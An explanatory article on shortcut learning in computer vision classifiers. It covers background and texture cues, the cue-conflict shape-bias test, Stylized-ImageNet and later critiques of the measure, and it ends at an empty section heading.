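# Texture, Background and Context Shortcuts in Computer Vision Models

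## Why image classifiers learn cues that are not the object

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "camel" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from large numbers of labelled pictures, not from written descriptions of each object. They often learn to rely partly on cues other than the object, such as the grass under an animal, the pattern of its coat, a photographer's watermark, or the traces a particular scanner leaves in a medical image. These classifiers work well only while such cues stay the same.

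*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects failures of this kind. Networks that seemed to classify cows well failed on cows outside the usual grassland. Another network detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

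### Training and testing

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the network then outputs one score per class. Training passes labelled pictures through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the scores depart from the correct label) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Standard training minimises the average loss over the whole training set, weighting every picture equally. This objective uses only pictures and labels, and does not specify which property of a picture should decide the answer.

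Most image classifiers are either convolutional neural networks (CNNs) or vision transformers (ViTs). A CNN slides small filters across the image. Its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges, and its later layers respond to combinations of those patterns. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and, at every layer, combines information from each patch with information from all the others. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can use either kind of network, and its name is now also used for a family of similar models. It learns to match pictures with their captions instead of learning a fixed list of classes, and it classifies a picture by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a cow", fits it best.

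Much of the research on these models uses ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset that researchers usually mean by the name, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking a model during development, and 100,000 test images.

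Developers test a classifier on pictures it did not see in training. A network that had only memorised its training pictures would fail this test, but the test detects few other problems. The ImageNet organisers gathered their validation and test pictures with the same strategy as the training pictures, and many other benchmarks are random splits of a single collection. An accidental link between label and background is therefore about as strong in the test pictures as in the training pictures.

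Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network scored well on new images with the same arrangement but guessed at random when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all classify images with the original arrangement correctly, so accuracy on those images cannot show which rule a network has learned.

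Random splitting also discards evidence about which patterns are stable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits whose makers shuffled samples from different writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. The shuffling hides patterns that hold for one writer but not the next, which a developer would want to find.

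### How a background comes to predict a label

Some links between objects and their surroundings exist in the world itself. Cows often stand on grass, so a representative sample of cow pictures will show many of them on grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls such links world-induced and distinguishes them from sampling-induced links, which come from the way people collect the data. For example, if the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's signature and the landbird pictures do not, the signature predicts the label in that dataset but probably not in others.

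The habits of photographers and collectors leave patterns in a dataset. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. When they used only cropped images of cars from five datasets, the classifier still named the source in 61% of cases, against 20% by chance. Some of the differences were visible, as Caltech-101 leaned towards side views of cars and ImageNet towards racing cars. Classifiers trained on one dataset to recognize pictures containing cars had a mean average precision of 53.4 out of 100 on that dataset's own test images and 27.5 on images from the other datasets. These methods predate the spread of deep networks, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how a current model would perform, but any learning method can pick up such patterns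 because they are in the images.

Web search and labelling also create links between labels and cues other than the object. ImageNet's makers sent the name of each class and its synonyms to several image search engines, then paid crowd workers to check the results. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the search query had already fixed the label. The workers only confirmed that a picture contained the named object. They were told to ignore clutter and did not know what the other classes were. By that standard the labels are very accurate, as Russakovsky and colleagues found only five errors in 1,500 test images. But when Tsipras and colleagues asked new annotators to name every object in 10,000 validation images, 2,156 of the images contained objects from more than one class. For 650 of those, most annotators picked a main object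 other than the one in the label.

On these disputed images, networks still predicted the ImageNet label far more often than they would have by choosing one of the objects at random. For example, pictures in the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform fills more of the frame than the helmet, and "military uniform" is also a class. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that networks exploit the fact that uniforms are common in ImageNet pictures from the helmet class, while helmets are rare in pictures from the uniform class. This raises accuracy on ImageNet but may not help on photographs from other sources.

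Camera location matters too. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) reports that classifiers trained on camera-trap photos from a handful of locations did poorly at new ones. Camera traps are fixed, so they photograph every passing animal against the same scenery, and the species common at a location become associated with its background. More data from the same sources does not remove these associations, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large and varied datasets still contain many of them.

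### Cues, core features and shortcuts

A cue is a property of an image that helps predict the label, such as an outline, a fur pattern, grass or a logo. A core feature is a cue that belongs to the object the label names. A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the object, and may not predict the label elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious or otherwise unintended cue, so it works on the usual test set but fails when the cue changes.

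The words "otherwise unintended" are needed because of texture. Fur belongs to the cat and is therefore a core feature. But Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, and few people would accept classifying it by texture rather than shape. What counts as spurious also depends on the task. The water behind a duck is spurious when sorting birds by species group but is the relevant feature when sorting the pictures by habitat.

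Researchers can test whether a classifier uses a cue by making a counterfactual edit, which changes that cue while keeping the object and correct label the same, for example by replacing the grass behind a cow with sand. They can use edited images to measure cue preference (which cue determines the answer when two cues point to different classes) or feature reliance (how much accuracy on ordinary images drops when a cue is removed or weakened).

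Another method, worst-group accuracy, needs no image editing. It groups the test images by both label and spurious cue, then takes the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land and water scenes, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured 97.3% average accuracy after standard training and 60.0% in the worst group.

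### Cows and camels in numbers

In a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can keep its training error low by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Real systems make similar errors. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* gives examples in which recognition software labelled cows correctly on an Alpine pasture but missed or misnamed them on a beach.

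Suppose a test set has equal numbers of cows and camels, all on grass or sand, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is right 95% of the time. A rule that looks only at the animal's shape is right 85% of the time, whatever the background. On a second test set with 95% of the cows on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the background rule's accuracy falls to 5%, while the shape rule's stays at 85%.

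| Group (invented numbers) | Share of usual test | Share of reversed test | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 47.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 85% |
| Cow on sand | 2.5% | 47.5% | 0% | 85% |
| Camel on sand | 47.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 85% |
| Camel on grass | 2.5% | 47.5% | 0% | 85% |
| Average, usual test | | | 95% | 85% |
| Average, reversed test | | | 5% | 85% |
| Worst group | | | 0% | 85% |

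The background rule is more accurate than the shape rule on the usual test, so standard training would favor it. A classifier with access to both cues can do no better on that test than the background rule. Take an animal that stands on grass and that the shape rule labels a camel. Grass is 19 times as common behind cows as behind camels (95 to 5), while the shape rule outputs "camel" only about 5.7 times as often for camels as for cows (85 to 15). The grass is therefore the stronger evidence, and "cow" is the better guess, right about 77% of the time. The ideal combination of the two cues gives the same answers as the background rule, so a network that learns to give those answers has fully met its training objective.

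If the shape rule were right 99% of the time, the odds would favor shape instead, and the ideal combination would follow shape whenever the cues conflicted. A trained network might not do the same.

### Predictivity and availability

The predictivity of a cue is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. In the invented example, it is 95% for the background and 85% for the shape. Networks do not always use the most predictive cue. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the word availability for the factors that lead a model to use a cue more than its predictivity alone would justify. Predictivity and availability are hard to separate in a photograph, since grass can be both a good predictor and a large green area. Hermann and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which they could set each by hand.

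Each example began as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matched the class with a chosen probability, called its predictivity. The core feature's predictivity stayed at 90%, while the shortcut's varied between 50% and 90%. Both numbers were then multiplied by separate amplification factors and spread over an input of 100 values. Strong amplification represents a cue that is large, intense or repeated many times. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) scales features in the same way in a synthetic version of the cows and camels problem. The animal's values are a hundredth the size of the background's, so a rule based on the animal alone needs very large weights.

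Hermann and colleagues measured a network's shortcut bias as how much more its answers followed the shortcut than did those of a statistically optimal classifier fitted to the same data. When both cues were 90% predictive, networks with eight layers followed the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they followed the shortcut even when it was the less predictive cue. The bias grew with the number of layers. Networks without any nonlinear function showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Networks also favoured a cue in a simple form over one that the experimenters had put through several further nonlinear transformations.

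Hermann and colleagues also analyzed mathematically a very wide network with one hidden layer, whose training behaves approximately like a simpler method, kernel regression. A linear network of this kind is equally sensitive to both cues, whatever their amplification. With the ReLU function, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the cue's amplification and *μ* is a number that rises with its predictivity (1.28 for a predictivity of 90%, 1.04 for 85%). By this formula, the network is more sensitive to a shortcut with 85% predictivity than to a core feature with 90% once the shortcut's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the core feature's.

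They conclude that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks, but their proof supports a weaker claim because it replaces the exact kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples of each class lie close together. The difference between the cues also appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity. The experiments support the conclusion more strongly than the proof does.

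Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common CNN, on images that each contained a circle and a square, with each shape's colour serving as a cue to the image's label. The network relied on the larger shape's colour. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied on the circle's colour even when it was the less predictive cue. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does, so size alone may explain part of the background's influence.

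Hermann and colleagues also tested networks on bird photographs from Waterbirds, keeping the predictivity of the bird at 99% and varying that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell on pictures where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than they would be for an optimal classifier. Part of this gap may arise because the networks started from random weights and saw at most 1,200 training pictures, which is few for learning what a waterbird looks like. However, enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or turning the background grey each made the networks classify more of the conflicting pictures by the bird. A network already trained on ImageNet also responded to such changes, although the earlier training helped it.

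Researchers still mostly infer a cue's availability in photographs from model behaviour. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a direct measure for realistic datasets. The measure uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. A cue is highly available if its labels line up with the table's main directions, along which the network learns fastest.

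*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how learning the easy cue first leaves an ordinary classifier with little pressure to learn the core feature. Once the spurious cue is enough to label most training images correctly and with confidence, the loss on those images is close to zero and they hardly change the weights. The exceptions, such as a cow on sand, still produce a large loss, but they are few, and the network can memorise them individually. The Waterbirds results of Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land, and the network classified 100% of the training pictures correctly but reached only 60.0% accuracy on the worst group of test pictures.

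## Texture against shape: the cue-conflict test and its results

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur indicate the same label, so accuracy on such photographs cannot show which of the two a network uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) built images in which shape and texture indicate different classes, showed them to people and CNNs, and counted how often each cue decided the answer.

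CNNs could classify images with scrambled shapes, but they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and lose the texture. These findings did not fit what many researchers assumed at the time, that a CNN combines edges into wheels and windows, and those into the shape of a car.

### How the test works

The test uses 16 everyday categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For each category, Geirhos and colleagues collected ten photographs of a single object on a white background and three texture images. They defined a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. For an animal, this was usually a patch of skin or fur. Few man-made objects have a distinctive surface, so their texture images showed many copies of the object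 together, such as a group of bottles. The researchers tested four CNNs and replaced any source image that one of them misclassified.

They first removed one cue at a time. On black silhouettes the CNNs did much worse than people, and the gap was wider on line drawings of the objects' edges. These results are weak evidence about texture, since a network trained only on photographs may fail on line drawings simply because they are unfamiliar.

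The main experiment therefore kept both cues but made them conflict. The researchers used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to create images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture categories matched, leaving 1,200 for analysis.

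Ten people classified the images in a dark cabin. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 milliseconds (the main text gives 300, but the trial length in the appendix fits 200), then a noise pattern for 200. The noise pattern limits the brain's feedback processing of the image, a step these four networks lack. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer.

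The four CNNs, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so their outputs had to be matched to the 16 categories. The matching uses WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) describes the calculation. A category's score is the average of the probabilities that the network gives to the ImageNet classes in that category. The score for "elephant", for example, is the average for "Indian elephant" and "African elephant". Classes outside all 16 categories do not count, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

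The shape bias is then:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained a ResNet-50 that chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The formula excludes the remaining 39.9% of images, for which the network chose a third category, such as "clock" for a cat with elephant skin. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it gives more shape answers or fewer texture answers. Studies also differ in how they average. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) computes a shape bias for each category and usually reports the median.

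### What people and CNNs answered

When people chose either the shape or the texture category, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar texture bias in a deeper network, a wider one and a very small one. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, was also biased toward texture, so the bias is not limited to networks trained on ImageNet.

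Both people and networks found many of the images hard to recognise. Critics also dispute whether the images separate shape from texture cleanly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the transferred textures keep colour and pieces of outline. Tartaglini and colleagues found that replacing the textured background with white raised every model's shape bias.

### BagNets: classifying from small patches

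A network might prefer texture partly because ImageNet rarely requires anything else. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images using only local information. They used a modified ResNet-50 called BagNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 can combine information from across the whole picture, but a BagNet gathers evidence for each class from small patches and ignores where each patch lies. It can detect a patch of fur or a beak, but it cannot check whether the beak is attached to a head.

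A BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard 224 × 224 input. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. With 17 × 17 patches, a BagNet matched AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues measured 70.0% even with 9 × 9 patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

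Small patches therefore carry enough information for most ImageNet labels, and standard training puts little pressure on a network to learn overall shape. This does not show that an ordinary ResNet-50 works like a BagNet. A patch can also contain a small piece of shape, such as an eye or the rim of a wheel, so local information includes more than texture.

### Stylized-ImageNet

To see whether a CNN would learn shape if texture stopped predicting the label, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet. They redrew every ImageNet picture once in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur, for example, keeps its outline, but its fur turns into brushwork unrelated to the class. They used a different style-transfer method from the one that produced the test images, so that a model could not do well on the test by relying on traces of a single method.

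BagNets performed much worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the stylised images, even after training on them. Top-5 accuracy was 10.0% for the BagNet with 9 × 9 patches, 48.9% for the one with 33 × 33 patches and 79.0% for the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images also reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised ones.

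Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. The architecture stayed the same, so the preference for texture must come largely from the training data.

The researchers also trained networks on both collections together. They compared the networks on ordinary ImageNet accuracy, object detection (finding objects and drawing boxes around them) on the Pascal VOC benchmark, and errors on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of simulated damage such as noise, blur, fog and compression.

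| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet accuracy (top guess) | Pascal VOC detection score | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network with the 81% shape bias (second row), which was trained only on stylised images, lost 16 points of ordinary accuracy and gained nothing on detection or ImageNet-C. Training on ordinary and stylised images together improved both results. On another set of distortions, including uniform noise and low contrast, the stylised-only network beat the ordinary network on almost every type except blur.

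### Does shape bias bring robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gains in robustness to the network's reliance on shape. They argued that rain, snow or noise easily disturbs a texture, while the outline of the object stays fairly stable. But stylised training also shows the network far more varied pictures, and this alone might explain the gains.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations by raising shape bias in another way, using edge maps, which are black-and-white line images that keep an object's contours and remove its texture. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. Every network except the ordinary one trained first on an altered set of images, then on that set and the ordinary images together. All reached about 87% accuracy on uncorrupted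 images.

The table gives their counts of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images. Applying the formula above to these counts gives the shape bias.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
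| Edge maps, then stylised | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with ordinary pictures | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but left the network slightly less accurate on damaged pictures than ordinary training did. Training with the blended pictures gave the best accuracy on damaged pictures, with only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it is strong data augmentation (altering training pictures to make them more varied), and that the increased shape bias is a by-product.

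They rank the networks by the number of shape answers. Ranking by the ratio instead puts stylised training first, at 94%, which fits the original explanation better. Their conclusion still holds, because the edge-map network has a shape bias of 75% and is the least robust of the six, while the most robust has a shape bias of 63%. A hundred images is a small sample, but the finding about robustness also held in their tests with 200 classes and deeper networks.

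The experiment tested damage such as noise and blur, so shape may still help with other changes. In Hermann and colleagues' training experiments, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, rose from 22.4% to about 30% as shape bias increased.

### Cropping, augmentation and labels

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, once with the shape as the correct answer and once with the texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters made up of many copies of a smaller letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large one. This suggests that the texture preference comes from the way networks learn from ImageNet.

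Part of the texture bias comes from random cropping, a routine training step that cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture and enlarges it. A small crop from a picture of a cat may contain only fur, which makes the outline an unreliable cue. Training on fixed crops from the centre raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%, but lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by about six points.

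Changing the appearance of the training pictures had a larger effect. Distorting the colours, blurring the picture or adding noise each raised ResNet-50's shape bias to between 25% and 31%. Combining all three with crops that covered at least 64% of the picture raised it to 48.7%. Applying the changes more often raised it to 55.2%, and training for three times as long raised it to 62.2%, all without using paintings. Over these steps, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

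The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching differently altered copies of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But training with labels on pictures altered in the same way gave 40.4%, so the alterations probably account for SimCLR's advantage. Training a ResNet-50 to predict how far a picture had been turned raised its shape bias to 32.3%, almost entirely because texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8% of images, while shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

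A network can have a low shape bias and still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the shape category from the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, and it was right 77.9% of the time, against 65.6% for texture and 6.25% by chance. Much of this shape information disappeared in the final layers. Mummadi and colleagues found something similar when they retrained only the scaling and shifting values in a network's normalisation layers on stylised pictures, which raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400.

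Raising a network's shape bias can also leave it unable to use texture when needed, for example to tell a lemon from an orange. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) used style transfer to blend pairs of training pictures. A network trained on only the shape labels recognised obelisks well but fur coats poorly. One trained on only the texture labels recognised brain coral well but did poorly on trolleybuses, whose sides may carry any advertisement.

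Their method gives each blended picture both labels. A chimpanzee with a lemon's texture counts as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon, so the network has to attend to both cues. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.4% to 76.9% for ResNet-50 and from 78.6% to 79.8% for the larger ResNet-152. Training ResNet-152 for twice as long without the blended pictures gave 79.1%, so extra computation explains only part of its gain. On Stylized-ImageNet, where texture is no help, ResNet-152's accuracy rose from 11.3% to 22.4%. A network trained this way was also slightly better than an ordinary one at recognising materials from photographs, a task that depends on texture. Of the results here, this is the clearest case of a network getting better at using shape without losing ordinary accuracy.

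### Transformers, scale and image-text training

In an early test, Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention over small neighbourhoods. Attention is the operation that transformers use. The modified network had a shape bias of 20.2%, about the same as the ordinary network's 23.2%. Transformers might be expected to favour shape because they combine information from distant parts of an image more readily than CNNs.

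Full vision transformers score higher. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured 45.4% for a ViT pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, compared with 22.3% for a ResNet-50 and 28.6% for a ResNet-152. The larger training set may account for some of the ViT's lead.

Training on images with captions raised shape bias in some models but not others. A CLIP model built on a large ViT had a shape bias of about 60%, but one built on ResNet-50 had only about 21%, slightly below that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Further training a CLIP ViT on ImageNet's labels lowered its shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1%, which again suggests that ImageNet classification rewards reliance on texture.

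Larger models do not reliably have a higher shape bias. Among CLIP-type models, one with about 5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) had a shape bias of 62% to 66%, depending on the wording of the class names, while a successor with 8 billion had one of 57% to 58%. The successor was still more accurate, meaning it chose either the shape or the texture category more often. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, the only models known to match people on this test were classifiers built from image generators.

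### Steering the answer with a prompt

A vision-language model that answers in words usually joins an image encoder, often a CLIP ViT, to a large language model. Gavrikov and colleagues gave such models the cue-conflict images with a multiple-choice question listing the 16 categories. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 64.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, scored 47.9%. All these models date from early 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current systems.

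Both the encoder and the language model affect a vision-language model's shape bias. The models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below that of their own encoder to 7.4 points above it. In the few models whose internal probabilities the researchers could examine, nearly all the probability went to a single answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an openly available model, the two most likely answers were the shape and texture categories for only 17.7% of the images. The encoder passes on information about both cues, but the language model seems to largely discard one of them.

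Users can influence that choice by how they word the question. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify either "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image. They also had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the shape bias and accuracy of each attempt as feedback. InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open model, had a shape bias of 68.3% under the neutral question. Prompts moved it as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in accuracy. The search for prompts used the same images as the final measurement, so it is unclear how well the prompts would work on new ones.

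Changing the image had a much greater effect. Adding noise, which destroys texture, raised the same model's shape bias to 91.7%, and cutting the image into shuffled patches, which destroys shape, lowered it to 6.1%. Both changes also made the model less accurate. Instructions have a limited effect on people too. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

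## Whether the cue-conflict score shows reliance on texture

The cue-conflict score measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, as when it labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Ordinary photographs seldom contain such conflicts, so the shape bias of about 22% that Geirhos and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 doesn't show how many ordinary cats the network would misclassify if their fur texture were removed.

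A network can prefer a cue without relying on it. For example, a network could recognise 95% of cats from the outline alone and 95% from the fur alone, but always classify by fur when the two conflict. Its shape bias would be 0%, yet it would stay 95% accurate when a filter removed the fur pattern. What a network encodes is a separate matter, since its inner layers can hold information about shape that the final layer ignores.

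### Shape inside the network

Hermann and colleagues had already found shape information in a late layer of a texture-biased AlexNet. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of a network's last stage encodes each cue. They redrew photographs from the Pascal VOC collection in five textures each, then paired images that shared either a shape (the same photograph in two textures) or a texture (two photographs in the same texture). For each of the 2,048 units in the last stage of a ResNet-50, they measured the correlation ρ, across pairs, between the unit's responses to the two images. A unit that encodes shape should respond similarly to images with the same shape. If the responses are normally distributed, their mutual information is at least −½ log(1 − ρ²).

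They then summed the correlations for each cue and used the totals to divide the 2,048 units among shape, texture and a remainder. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 349 shape units (17.0%) and 692 texture units (33.8%). Training on Stylized-ImageNet alone changed the split to 536 shape and 477 texture units. These counts are estimated proportions and do not identify individual shape detectors. A BagNet limited to 9 × 9 patches cannot represent a whole outline but still had 276 shape units, so most of the ResNet-50's 349 may reflect small pieces of contour.

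Islam and colleagues also froze trained networks and added a small module that learned to draw the object's silhouette from the frozen layers. One network trained on stylised images labelled a bird correctly, but the module could recover only part of the bird's silhouette. So a network can give the shape answer without encoding the whole shape.

### Problems with the test images

Style transfer paints the elephant skin over both the cat and the wall behind it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a CNN adds up local evidence across the picture, so this extra area favours the texture class. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested how much the area matters by altering the cue-conflict images while keeping one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 unchanged.

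| Change to the images | Shape bias | Images given either the shape or the texture label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Incomplete objects left out | 23.2% | 65.7% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, incomplete objects left out | 72.8% | 66.5% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Replacing the background tripled the shape bias without making the images any harder to classify. The preference for texture rose in proportion as the researchers faded the original background back in. Shrinking the object also raised the shape bias. The researchers expected this because an object's textured area falls with the square of its size, while the length of its outline falls only in proportion to its size.

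A white background also makes the outline stand out, so the 66.3% is not a corrected value for the network's true preference. Geirhos and colleagues had found a texture bias even on a plain background when they filled silhouettes with texture. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside an object, which style transfer preserves and a filled silhouette lacks. The same network can therefore score from 21% to 89%, depending on how much of each cue the images contain.

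The two cues are also hard to separate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compared models' accuracy by category on stylised shapes, silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the stylised shapes correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the stylised images test contours more than overall form. Accuracy on the transferred textures also correlated somewhat with accuracy on the pure shape images, which suggests that some outline was transferred with the texture.

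People often cannot recognise the cues either. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape and texture categories of cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement between them was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In one image, elephant texture hides a keyboard almost completely. Kim and colleagues trace part of the problem to the 16 categories, which came from earlier work on damaged images and favour large, rigid objects. A metal surface, for example, is a poor clue that an object is a car or a boat.

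If people often could not identify the textures, their 96% shape bias may partly reflect that difficulty. Burgert and colleagues add that participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered uncertain people towards shape. Their own study used written category names instead but did not repeat the conflict test, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### How signal strength determines preference

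Wolff and Wolff also tested whether CNNs have a built-in preference for texture once the cues are equally strong. They drew ten simple features on a black background: three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each class combined two features, such as a plus sign with a blue circle. They divided the 45 possible pairs into nine sets of five classes and trained a ResNet-18 on each set. They then showed the networks mixed pairs, such as the plus sign from one class beside the coloured circle from another, and counted how often the networks chose each feature's class.

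A feature won more often the more pixels it covered. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences swapped too, and shapes, textures and colours had no advantage of their own. A feature won less often when its hue varied from image to image, when it resembled the feature of another class, or when it was missing from some training images. Wolff and Wolff summarise the results as preference equals signal (pixel count) minus noise. They give no units or weights for the terms, so the formula gives only the direction of each effect and cannot predict a score.

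Networks do not always rely on the cue that covers the most pixels. Wolff and Wolff repeated an earlier experiment in which each handwritten digit came with a single pixel whose position indicated its class. The network learned the perfectly consistent pixel rather than the larger but more variable digits, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 13% when the pixel was removed. When Wolff and Wolff trained only on the most typical examples of each digit, the network began to use the digits.

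These results match the account of availability above and show that a CNN need not prefer texture. But they come from small networks trained from scratch on drawings, so they don't show which features a CNN learns to use from ImageNet photographs.

### Removing one cue at a time

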